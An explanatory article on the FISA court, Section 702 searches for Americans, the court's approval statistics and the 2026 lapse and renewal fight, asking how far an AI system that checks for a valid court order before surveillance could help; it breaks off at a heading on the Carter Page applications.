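# The FISA court and Section 702 searches as a model for AI that checks for a court order

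## What the FISA court is and what a warrant-checking AI would do

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, usually called the FISA court, is a federal court in Washington that hears the United States government's requests to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). For thirty years its main work was to decide whether officials could wiretap or search a particular target. In 2008 Congress gave it a second task. Under Section 702 of the Act, the court reviews each year the rules agencies follow for collecting foreigners' messages without a separate order for each person, and for handling what they collect.

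Some writers on AI and law want any AI system that does intelligence work to confirm that the necessary court order exists before it acts. The FISA court has issued such orders for more than four decades, so its record is a good place to learn how much this check could achieve.

### Why Congress put a judge between officials and wiretaps

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* presents its findings on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In one program, Operation SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its Army predecessor copies of millions of international telegrams between August 1945 and May 1975. The NSA said the original purpose was to obtain the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign targets,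 but two of the companies supplied virtually every international telegram they carried for Americans. The committee estimated that analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month in the program's later years.

The NSA also kept "watch lists" of names, which it used to pick messages out of the traffic it intercepted. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for information on foreign influence over peace groups and "Black Power" organizations. Over the next six years about 1,200 American names went onto the civil disturbance list, some 950 of them from the FBI. Between 1969 and 1973 the NSA sent other agencies roughly 2,000 reports because of the American names on its lists. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the people on the lists.

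Nobody obtained a warrant for either program. Before 1973 the NSA generally let the agency that submitted a name decide whether the request was lawful. The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute limited the agency's interception work. He believed the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, did not apply when the NSA intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. From 1969 the NSA also kept its own name and the usual serial numbers off the watch-list reports. Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general, learned of the lists in 1973 only because a criminal prosecution had led him to ask the agencies about wiretaps. He and the attorney general then advised the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality".

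In a smaller program, an agency got around a legal limit that it had itself recognized. The federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to callers arranging drug deals from public telephone booths in New York, but concluded that it could not lawfully tap the booths. So it asked the NSA to monitor the international links that carried the calls. As the Church Committee pointed out, this gave the government access to calls from cities all over the country, whereas a wiretap would have reached only a few booths.

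The FBI's own wiretaps had a longer history. *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance* (1976), a companion study by the Church Committee, traces the practice back to the Roosevelt administration, with presidents and attorneys general authorizing taps without a judge. The people who wanted the surveillance and the people who approved it were thus in the same branch of government. Senator Walter Mondale, a member of the committee, feared that a future president could use the NSA to spy on Americans and chill dissent, and according to PBS the committee decided that oversight had to come from outside the executive branch.

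In the 1972 Keith case, the Supreme Court had suggested that the Fourth Amendment might require a warrant for national security investigations. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present* attributes the 1978 Act to that decision and the committee's report. President Carter signed the Act on 25 October 1978, and the Chief Justice named the first judges the following May, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Implementation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

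### The judges, the secrecy and the one-sided hearings

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven judges, up from seven before Congress enlarged it in 2001. All are federal trial judges, nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate, who do this work alongside their regular cases. The Chief Justice of the United States alone chooses them for the court, without a further Senate vote. They must come from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington so that someone can handle emergencies. A judge can serve for at most seven years, with no second term. According to the court's website, one judge is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of what comes in.

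Hearings are almost always *ex parte*, meaning that only the government appears. The person it wants to watch does not know about the hearing and has no lawyer there. The intelligence agencies' public guide, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, explains that notice to the target would generally defeat the purpose of the surveillance and that the case rests on classified information. The first reason applies equally to ordinary criminal wiretaps, which judges also approve after hearing one side. But a criminal wiretap often leads to a trial, where the defendant can challenge it. Much intelligence surveillance never reaches a courtroom, so the FISA hearing may be the only time anyone outside the executive branch examines the case for it.

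Since 2015 the law has provided for an *amicus*, an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance, to give the court independent arguments. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment would not be appropriate. The amicus does not represent the target. Under OpenJurist's text of *50 U.S.C. § 1803*, an amicus may address only the issues the court identifies and see only the materials the court considers relevant.

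The Court of Review sits above the FISA court and has three judges, whom the Chief Justice also selects. Its main job is to hear the government's appeals when a FISA judge denies an application. A target who does not know about an order cannot appeal it, and the Court of Review had no occasion to meet until 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2007) counted one published opinion from the FISA court in its first 28 years. The public can read far more today, because the Director of National Intelligence must consider for release every opinion that includes a significant interpretation of law. The applications, which contain the facts about particular people, remain secret.

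### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The 1978 Act works through individual orders, each naming one target. A judge may grant an order only on probable cause, meaning that the facts give good reason to believe the target is a foreign power or the agent of one. A foreign power can be a government or an international terrorist group.

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit a *certification* once a year stating the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect, along with the procedures that the agencies will follow. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether these documents meet the statute and the Fourth Amendment but, in the court's words, "does not rule on each proposed target". Agency staff pick the targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States, and American email, telephone and internet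 companies must hand over the targets' communications. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from about 246,000 in 2022, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance*.

The law protects *U.S. persons*, meaning citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States, and American companies and associations. Agencies may not target U.S. persons under Section 702, but they do acquire U.S. persons' messages.

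Suppose an engineer in Ohio, an American citizen, exchanges emails with a businessman abroad. The NSA is targeting him because it believes he buys parts for a foreign weapons program. His email provider hands over his messages, including the ones the engineer sent him. Acquiring her messages because she wrote to a target is called *incidental collection*. The emails go into a store of raw Section 702 data, which nobody has yet reviewed or stripped of protected details about Americans. Months later, an FBI agent working on a different matter searches the data for the engineer's email address, and her emails to the businessman appear.

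The agent has run a *query*, meaning that he used a name, address or other term to retrieve raw Section 702 data. Because the term identifies an American, it is a *U.S.-person query*. Critics call it a backdoor search because the agent is reading an American's messages without the order he would have needed to collect them from her directly. The agencies answer that they already hold the messages lawfully and that these searches often protect the American involved, for example by locating a hostage or warning the victim of a cyberattack. The search must have an authorized purpose, be properly limited and rest on specific facts that make it reasonably likely to return what the rules allow. The agent applies this standard himself, supervised by his own agency and the Justice Department, and does not have to show a judge probable cause.

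The argument over the word "incidental" predates Section 702. In 1973 the NSA conceded that it had targeted particular American names but told the attorney general that it had collected their messages as "an incidental and unintended act". The Church Committee compared the initial interception to a vacuum cleaner. It asked Congress to decide whether the NSA should be allowed to share what it collected about Americans, with whom and under what controls, and Congress is still debating a version of that question.

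Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The last full renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, ran for two years, and after several short extensions the section lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026 and the law allows collection until that approval runs out (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Individual orders come under a different part of FISA, which does not expire, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s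 Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pressing for a renewal before the newly elected Congress takes its seats.

### The proposal and its four questions

A warrant-checking AI would be a government AI system that must confirm the required court order before it collects, searches or discloses information. In the example, the FBI agent would ask an AI assistant to find everything the engineer had written. The assistant would first determine whether the law requires an order for that search. If so, it would look for the order and compare it with the request. If the order were missing or didn't cover the search, the assistant would refuse to go on, even if the agent or the agent's superiors told it to proceed. In 1978 Congress required officials to go to a judge before they listened, and the AI would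 extend that rule by checking that they had done so.

Whether such a check works depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does this act need an order? A wiretap on the engineer's telephone in Ohio does. Collecting the businessman's email needs only a certification that covers his category. The agent's search of messages already in the database needs no order from a judge under the present rules, so software that applied the law as it stands would let the search through. Lawyers can also disagree about the answer, and in 1976 the NSA's general counsel saw no need for a warrant in programs that the attorney general had already called into question.

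2. Does a genuine, current order exist? In 1945 the telegraph companies' own lawyers advised them that the interception would be illegal in peacetime. The companies went ahead on the word of senior officials. Software would have to tell an order from an assurance, and a valid order from an expired or forged one. The events of 2026 show that even the date can mislead. A system that looked only at the statute would have halted all Section 702 collection on 12 June, although the court's certification was still in force.

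3. Does the order cover this person, this data and this purpose? A FISA judge can shorten the period that the government asked for, or attach special conditions on how it handles what it collects. The order may therefore be real and still not reach the act in hand. SHAMROCK began with the telegrams of foreign targets, and analysts later searched the same telegrams for the names of Americans.

4. Were the facts behind the order true? The judge hears from a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance, and nobody speaks for the target. If their account is wrong, the court may still issue an order that is authentic, up to date and precise. Software that compared the request with the order would find nothing amiss, because the fault would lie in the application.

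The FISA court's record offers evidence on each of the four.

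## How the court approves surveillance in advance

The FBI would need an individual order from a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap the engineer in Ohio, while the NSA can collect the emails of the businessman abroad under a yearly certification. An AI that checks for a court order would have to recognize both kinds of approval, as well as the situations in which officials may lawfully start surveillance before a judge has ruled.

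### How the FBI obtains an individual order

Suppose FBI agents believe the engineer knows what the parts are for and is helping the businessman's government obtain them. They want to listen to her phone calls. An agent sets out the facts in a sworn statement, which becomes the core of an application to the court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target. It must explain why the FBI agent believes that she works for a foreign power and that a foreign power or its agent uses the phone. It must also state what communications the FBI wants, how long it wants to listen, and what rules, called *minimization procedures*, will limit what it collects about U.S. persons.

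Justice Department lawyers review the agent's account and prepare the application. A senior national security official certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence and that ordinary investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. The attorney general must approve the application before it goes to a judge, who is the first person outside the executive branch to handle it.

The rules for the judge's decision are in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*. The judge has to find that:

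- a federal officer made the application and the attorney general approved it
- the facts submitted give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each telephone line or place the government wants to monitor
- the minimization procedures meet the legal definition
- the application is complete and, if the target is a U.S. person, the senior official's certification is not "clearly erroneous".

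Judges decide for themselves whether there is probable cause, but they work from the facts the government gives them. They may consider the target's past activities as well as her current ones. They cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or political protest. If the FBI's only evidence were that the engineer had published articles praising the businessman's government, the judge would have to deny the application.

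A judge who makes all four findings must issue the order, as requested or with changes. The judge has no general power to reject an application that meets the test just because the surveillance seems unwise. The accuracy of the application therefore matters a great deal. In 2024 Congress told the attorney general to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications against U.S. persons would be accurate and complete. The government conducts that review itself, before the judge sees the application.

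The court's order would name the engineer, list the telephone line, and give an end date. It would describe the communications the FBI may record and the method it may use, including whether agents may enter her home or office to install equipment. It would direct the FBI to follow the minimization procedures. If the FBI asked, the order would also require the telephone company to help without revealing the surveillance, and the FBI would pay the company the usual rate for that help.

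Software could check an order like this fairly easily. If an agent asked for recordings of the engineer's office telephone and the order listed only her mobile, the mismatch would be obvious. But some targets change telephones often, and a judge can approve surveillance without knowing every line in advance. In those cases, the government normally has ten days after it starts monitoring a new telephone to tell the court where the telephone is and why agents think the target uses it. The judge can extend that to sixty days. During that time, the surveillance may be lawful even though neither the order nor any later filing mentions the new number.

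An order against a U.S. person lasts as long as the surveillance needs, up to 90 days. An order against a foreign power, or against a foreign power's agent who is not a U.S. person, can last up to a year. For those agents, the limit on a first order was 120 days until Congress raised it in 2024. To continue surveillance after an order ends, the government must obtain an extension. Since 2024, the judge who issued the original order against a U.S. person must also decide on any extension, where practicable. Having read the first account of the facts, that judge may notice if the second one differs. The judge may also check whether the government followed the minimization procedures, but the statute does not require this.

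### When surveillance can start before a judge rules

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court afterwards. The attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to obtain an order and that the facts would support one. Someone must tell a FISA judge at the time of the decision, and a full application must follow as soon as practicable and within seven days. Without an order, surveillance must stop when agents have the information they sought, when the judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

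If the judge never approves the surveillance, the government cannot use what it already gathered as evidence in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. It also cannot use or disclose information it gathered about a U.S. person without that person's consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

On the third day of an emergency wiretap, an AI that looked for a signed court order would find none, but it would be wrong to conclude that the wiretap was illegal. It would also be wrong to accept an agent's word that there was an emergency. The AI would need to find the attorney general's authorization and the notice to the judge, track the seven-day limit, and restrict use of the recordings if the judge denied the order.

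A shorter emergency period applies when a foreign target enters the United States. Suppose the businessman flies to Chicago. Section 702 covers only people outside the United States, so the NSA should stop targeting him. The head of the agency can let the surveillance continue for up to 72 hours if a gap would threaten someone's life or risk serious injury, but must promptly notify the attorney general and request emergency surveillance under the ordinary rules. The 72 hours start when the agency reasonably believes he is in the country, which may be some time after he lands.

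According to the Congressional Research Service, the president, acting through the attorney general, can authorize up to a year of surveillance without a court order on communications channels that only foreign powers use, such as a dedicated line between an embassy and its capital. The attorney general must certify under oath that there is no substantial likelihood of acquiring a U.S. person's communications. An AI that required a court order for every wiretap would therefore block surveillance that Congress allows without one.

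### The yearly approval under Section 702

Each year, the government submits certifications and their accompanying procedures to the court under Section 702. Four certifications were in force under the court's 2025 approvals, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Staff at the Board, a federal agency that reviews surveillance programs, wrote the report, and a full Board did not vote on it. The certifications cover foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons and sensitive technology, and international drug trafficking. The court approved the drug certification in April 2025, after first rejecting some of the rules proposed for it. No certification is specific to hackers, but an agency can target them if they fit one of the four.

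The accompanying targeting procedures set out how analysts establish that a person is a foreigner abroad and avoid collecting messages sent entirely within the United States. Minimization procedures limit how agencies keep and share what they collect. For example, an agency that wants to pass on the engineer's name generally has to show that the reader needs it to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Querying procedures set the standard for searching raw data and require a record of every search term that identifies a U.S. person. Since 2018, Congress has required each agency to have separate querying procedures.

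The judge checks that the submission is complete and that the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence have attested that a significant purpose of the collection is to obtain foreign intelligence. The judge must also decide whether the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court has held that this depends on how agencies apply the procedures, so the judge also considers their past violations. If the judge finds shortcomings, the court can order the government to correct them. Otherwise it approves collection for up to a year.

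The court normally has sixty days to rule on a Section 702 submission. Since 2024 it has had to appoint at least one amicus for each submission, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the court appointed amici for every submission made between the 2024 law and the end of the 2025 review. An outside lawyer can therefore challenge the rules that will govern surveillance of hundreds of thousands of targets, whereas in most individual cases the judge hears only from the government.

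After the court approves a certification, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence can send communications companies *directives*, which are written demands for help collecting targets' messages. A company can challenge a directive before the court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it.

A directive issued by the right officials under a valid certification still has no legal force if the company receiving it is not a kind of provider the law covers. The court ruled in 2022 that one company was not, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Shortly before the 2024 law passed, the Justice Department promised Congress it would use the wider definition only for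 the kind of company involved in the 2022 case. An AI that read only the statute would conclude that the government could send directives to many companies it has promised to exclude.

The approvals also differ by agency. Only the NSA and the FBI collect the data, but the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search parts of it. The counterterrorism center sees only data collected under the terrorism certification, and as a rule only the NSA and the CIA see raw data from the drug certification. The FBI normally receives a target's messages only if the target is relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open, so in 2025 it had data from about 3% of targets. The FBI agent in the earlier example could find the engineer's emails only if the businessman were among that 3%. An AI checking the search would need to identify the agent's agency and the certification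 under which the NSA had collected the emails.

### Analysts choose the targets

Analysts follow people by their *selectors*, such as an email address or telephone number. Before the NSA can collect from the businessman's email address, analysts must assess that everyone known to use it is a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. They must also have reason to expect that he has, receives or is likely to communicate intelligence covered by one of the certifications. The agency that nominates him and the agency that targets him both assess who uses the address, and no judge sees his name before collection begins.

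Congress exempted this collection from the requirement for an individual order. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore compares calling it "warrantless" to calling a microwave oven "unlicensed," which is accurate, but nobody needs a license for a microwave. Since no order names the businessman, an AI could usefully look for the analysts' written reasons for targeting him. It would then be checking an official's judgment, and it could learn from the court's approval only what standard the official was supposed to meet.

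One limit depends on motive. Agencies may not target a foreigner as a pretext for getting the messages of someone in the United States. If an analyst targeted the businessman to read the engineer's emails, the collection would be illegal, even though the businessman was a foreigner abroad, the certification was valid and his email provider had received a proper directive. The paperwork would probably look the same if the targeting were lawful.

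The number of Section 702 targets rose by about 20% in 2025, from 291,824 to 349,823, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Section 702 does not require the court's eleven part-time judges to consider each target individually, and it is hard to see how they could do so for that many people.

The published record of compliance with the targeting procedures is very good. From June 2021 to November 2024, the compliance rate was at least 99.82% for the NSA and at least 99.96% for the FBI. The minimum rates from December 2018 to May 2021 were slightly higher, at 99.85% and 99.99%. The Board's staff concluded that the agencies very rarely target Americans, even by mistake, or foreigners without a valid intelligence purpose.

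Officials calculate the rates by dividing the number of incidents they know about in a given period by the average number of selectors under collection in that period, then subtracting the result from 100%. An incident can be serious, such as collecting from the wrong account, or minor, such as incomplete paperwork or a late notice. The rate is therefore not the share of targets that analysts chose correctly, and it leaves out errors that nobody discovered. If each of the 349,823 targets had one selector, and all were under collection at once, even 0.18% would come to about 630 incidents. The figures are reasonable evidence that known mistakes are rare, but they cannot show whether the agencies have good reasons for wanting so many targets.

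### How collection outlived the statute

When Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the rest of Title VII of FISA, which covers surveillance of people abroad, also lapsed, including Sections 703 and 704, which had provided for individual orders against Americans overseas. The rules for wiretapping the engineer in Ohio did not change.

Another clause, in the 2008 law that created Section 702, keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect under the old rules until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the court's latest approval to 17 March 2026. The Brennan Center is a policy institute that campaigns for limits on these searches, but it agrees with the Congressional Research Service that the approval remains valid after the statute expires. In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*,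 Representative Jamie Raskin said the authority would end on 17 March 2027 or later, though a strict count of one year from the approval would end on 16 March.

Even that one-day difference is difficult to settle from public documents, because the March 2026 order is secret. So is the opinion in which the court objected to some of the agencies' search tools. When the Congressional Research Service wrote about the lapse in June, it relied on statements by lawmakers and congressional aides for the fact that the approval existed. The government then missed a 13 September deadline to declassify the opinion, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*. A government AI might have access to the order, but outsiders could not confirm that the AI had read it correctly.

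The companies had to decide in June whether they were still obliged to help. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that they might stop. He said that a couple of major companies had threatened to stop when the law nearly expired in 2024, and that their concern was protection from lawsuits. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called a lapse "uncharted territory".

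The legal case for continuing to comply is strong. The transition clause extends the companies' protection from lawsuits to every directive still in force, so a company takes on no new liability by complying, and it faces the daily fine if it refuses. The court has dealt with a similar dispute before. Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under Section 702's temporary predecessor, which expired in 2008. The court ruled that the directive had survived the expiration and ordered Yahoo to comply. The Court of Review upheld the result, although it did not address whether the FISA court still had jurisdiction after the law expired. Congress later strengthened the transition clause, according to the Brennan Center.

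Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that he did not think the lapse was a "horrific risk", but he considered it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension. Predictions that collection would continue have held up so far. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted Congress to act soon because he worried that companies might refuse to comply.

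An AI in this situation would have to read the repealed section, the transition clause, the secret court order and the directive to the company, and understand how they fit together. Even then, some requests would remain doubtful. The transition clause clearly protects a directive that a company received in May. It is less clear that the clause would support a new directive to a different company in October, since the Congressional Research Service describes it as covering directives already in effect at the time of the repeal. A cautious system would send that question to a lawyer.

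### The votes on renewal

Congress delayed the lapse with two short extensions, which moved the expiry date from April 2026 to 12 June. In the spring, House Democrats and some House Republicans voted against renewals of eighteen months and five years, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. The eighteen-month bill would have left the existing rules unchanged.

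On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to renew Section 702 until April 2029. The bill would have required FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, and had ODNI review every FBI search for an American each month. It did not require a warrant, and it included an unrelated ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

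By then President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats said Pulte might use intelligence against the president's opponents, and they refused to extend Section 702 while he was the president's choice. On 11 June the House rejected a last short extension, with nineteen Republicans voting against it. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* reports that the vote was 198 to 218 and that the extension would have lasted three weeks. Trump named Clayton as his nominee for the permanent post the same day, but Congress left Washington without agreeing on an extension.

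The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the outgoing Congress to renew Section 702 because he expects the new one to pass "a very different 702". Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Warner has said a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubts that it can pass at all.

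Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the CIA have asked Congress to act by 9 December. On 12 November, 27 organizations wrote to congressional leaders to oppose using the defense bill. They objected that members would have no separate vote on whether searches for Americans should require a warrant. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reported no decision since.

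If Congress does nothing, the Congressional Research Service expects the Section 702 authority to end when the court's approval expires. The government would then generally have to seek an order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets might not qualify, because an analyst can now choose a foreigner simply because he is likely to have useful information.

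Senator John Cornyn and Adam Klein, who directs the Strauss Center, argue that if Congress waits until next year, officials may not have time to obtain new approvals before the old ones run out. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that once the government applies for new approvals, the existing ones continue until the court rules. If she is right, collection could lawfully continue after mid-March while an application is pending. However, the government may not be able to apply while the statute remains repealed.

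On 6 June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order authorizing surveillance, if necessary, to make up for the loss of Title VII. If the president signed such an order, an AI would have his authorization but no approval from the court, and someone would have to decide in advance whether the AI should treat the order as sufficient.

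## Is the court a rubber stamp?

Critics have long called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it almost never turns the government down. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counts 33,900 government requests between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied eleven, or about one in 3,000. If the critics are right, an AI that confirmed there was a court order would establish little more than that the government had asked for one.

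### What the approval figures count

*Secrets of the Secret Court* (2018) links the rubber-stamp charge to the court's one-sided hearings, in which the target has no chance to object. Judges also rarely changed what the government asked for, at least in older figures. By 2013, they had modified 533 of more than 35,000 applications, or about 1.5% (Federal Bar Association, 2016).

The attorney general's yearly statistics for Congress count only final applications. But the government normally sends the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling, and a judge can object to the draft. If the government corrects the problem, the statistics show an ordinary approval, and if it drops the application, they don't count it.

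In 2015 Congress required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish a yearly count, the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The report counts drafts as denials if the government abandoned them after learning that the court would not approve them. It records a modification when a judge makes a substantive change to the order the government proposed, such as shortening it, adding a reporting requirement or changing the description of a target. It records a partial denial when a judge approves some targets, places or methods and refuses others.

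Refusals are more common when the count includes abandoned drafts. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, after rejecting only 21 in the previous four decades. This comparison overstates the change because the published totals left out abandoned drafts for most of those decades.

The table gives the Administrative Office's figures for the last two years. It covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, and leaves out one application that was still pending at the end of 2024.

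| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 307 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress both its own count and the Administrative Office's for 2025. By the department's count, the government filed 254 final applications. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified eight of the proposed orders. The share of modified orders is about 3% by the department's count and 32% by the Administrative Office's. The department's total is three lower, probably because the government dropped three applications before filing them in final form, and the Administrative Office counted those as full denials.

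Both counts cover a small part of the surveillance the court oversees. In 2025, orders for electronic surveillance targeted between 500 and 999 people, while Section 702 surveillance targeted hundreds of thousands. A Section 702 certification can cover many thousands of people, but it counts as one submission in the statistics, just as an application to wiretap the engineer in Ohio would.

### Judge Walton's letters

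In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed several secret surveillance programs, and the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the court how it handled the government's requests. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in July and October. Walton (2013) described a good deal of bargaining that the published figures left out.

A lawyer on the court's staff reads each draft application and often calls the Justice Department with questions. The lawyer then writes an analysis for the judge, pointing out any weaknesses. After reading the application and the analysis, the judge usually forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The judge might want more facts, a shorter order or a hearing.

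The government can add the facts, ask for a hearing to contest the judge's conditions, file the application unchanged, or drop it. Walton wrote that the government altered many applications before filing the final versions and withheld others entirely, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. The court's lawyers spoke to the government every day and met its representatives anywhere from once or twice a month to two or three times a week.

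In his October letter, Walton reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013. These were changes to the information the government had provided or to the powers it received, and did not include corrections of typing errors. Walton believed the three months were typical, but he acknowledged that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

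Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that the court knew by 1 July that it was under scrutiny, so its judges may have been stricter than usual. Judges modified 21% of proposed orders in 2024 and 32% in 2025, even though the Administrative Office, unlike Walton, does not count applications in which the government merely added facts to satisfy the judge. The strictness evidently outlasted the summer of 2013, but there are no comparable figures from before Snowden's disclosures.

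Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, had a different complaint. CIO, a technology news outlet, quoted him as saying the figure was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on. His criticism is still fair, because the Administrative Office lists the kinds of change that count as modifications but does not say how often judges make each one. Cutting a 90-day wiretap to 30 days matters a great deal to the target, while requiring an extra report to the court may make no difference to her.

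### Other judges who hear only one side

Walton also compared his court with the judges who approve wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. From 2008 to 2012, those judges refused five of 13,593 applications, and Walton concluded that they approved a larger share than the FISA court did. In Clarke's longer series, the ordinary judges refused about four applications in 10,000 and the FISA court about three. By either comparison, the FISA court's approval rate is normal for American wiretap judges.

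Clarke gathered data on several other kinds of proceeding in which a judge hears only one side and found similarly lopsided results in all of them. He concluded that the debate should be about the advantages and drawbacks of one-sided hearings in general, rather than evils supposedly unique to this court.

An innocent explanation for the pattern is that government lawyers who appear before the same judges every week learn what those judges will accept. They have little reason to spend time on applications that are likely to fail, so they drop most weak ones before anyone counts them. In a lawsuit between private parties, by contrast, both sides may go to court expecting to win, and one of them must be wrong.

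However, Clarke's comparison would look the same if every kind of one-sided hearing let bad requests through. An officer who exaggerates to get a criminal wiretap also runs some risk of being exposed at trial, but that risk is much smaller for intelligence wiretaps. Two courts could therefore approve the same share of applications even if officials had much less reason to be careful in one of them.

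The Federal Bar Association cites Robertson, a former FISA judge, who thought that a court needed to hear both sides of an argument to be informed. Walter Mondale served on the Church Committee and came to doubt the court that Congress created after the committee's investigation. He co-wrote *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher, 2016), an article about the court after the September 11 attacks. We cannot learn much about the court's newer work by comparing it with ordinary wiretaps, because judges in criminal cases do not approve yearly rules for collecting the messages of people whom officials will choose later.

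### Why the approval rate cannot settle the question

Suppose the government submits 1,000 applications, and 20 of them do not meet the legal test. The judge rejects 10 of those 20 and approves everything else. The approval rate is then 99%, and 10 of the 990 orders should not have been issued. If all 1,000 applications had met the test, a perfect judge would have approved every one, so the better system would look more like a rubber stamp because its approval rate would be higher.

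The table adds two other cases. In each, the judge never rejects a good application.

| Bad applications in 1,000 | Bad ones the judge catches | Approval rate | Share of approved orders that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 10 | 99% | 4% |

A court could approve 100% of applications because the applications are excellent or because the judge catches nothing. If it approves 99%, the share of bad orders could be 1%, 4% or some other figure, depending on the assumptions.

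Let *b* be the share of applications that are bad and *c* the share of bad ones that the judge catches. The approval rate is 1 − *bc*, and the error rate among approved applications is *b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*). We can't work out the error rate from the approval rate alone, because the approval rate depends only on the product of *b* and *c*, while the error rate depends on each separately. Counting modifications as well as denials gives a better idea of how hard the judges work, but we still can't tell from those counts how many bad applications they missed.

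Likewise, if a warrant-checking AI refused one request in a hundred, nobody could tell from that number whether it was catching most of the unlawful requests or very few. To find the error rate, someone has to check the approved requests against the facts. The Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog with some independence from the department's leadership, has done this for a small number of FISA applications.

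### The Carter Page applications

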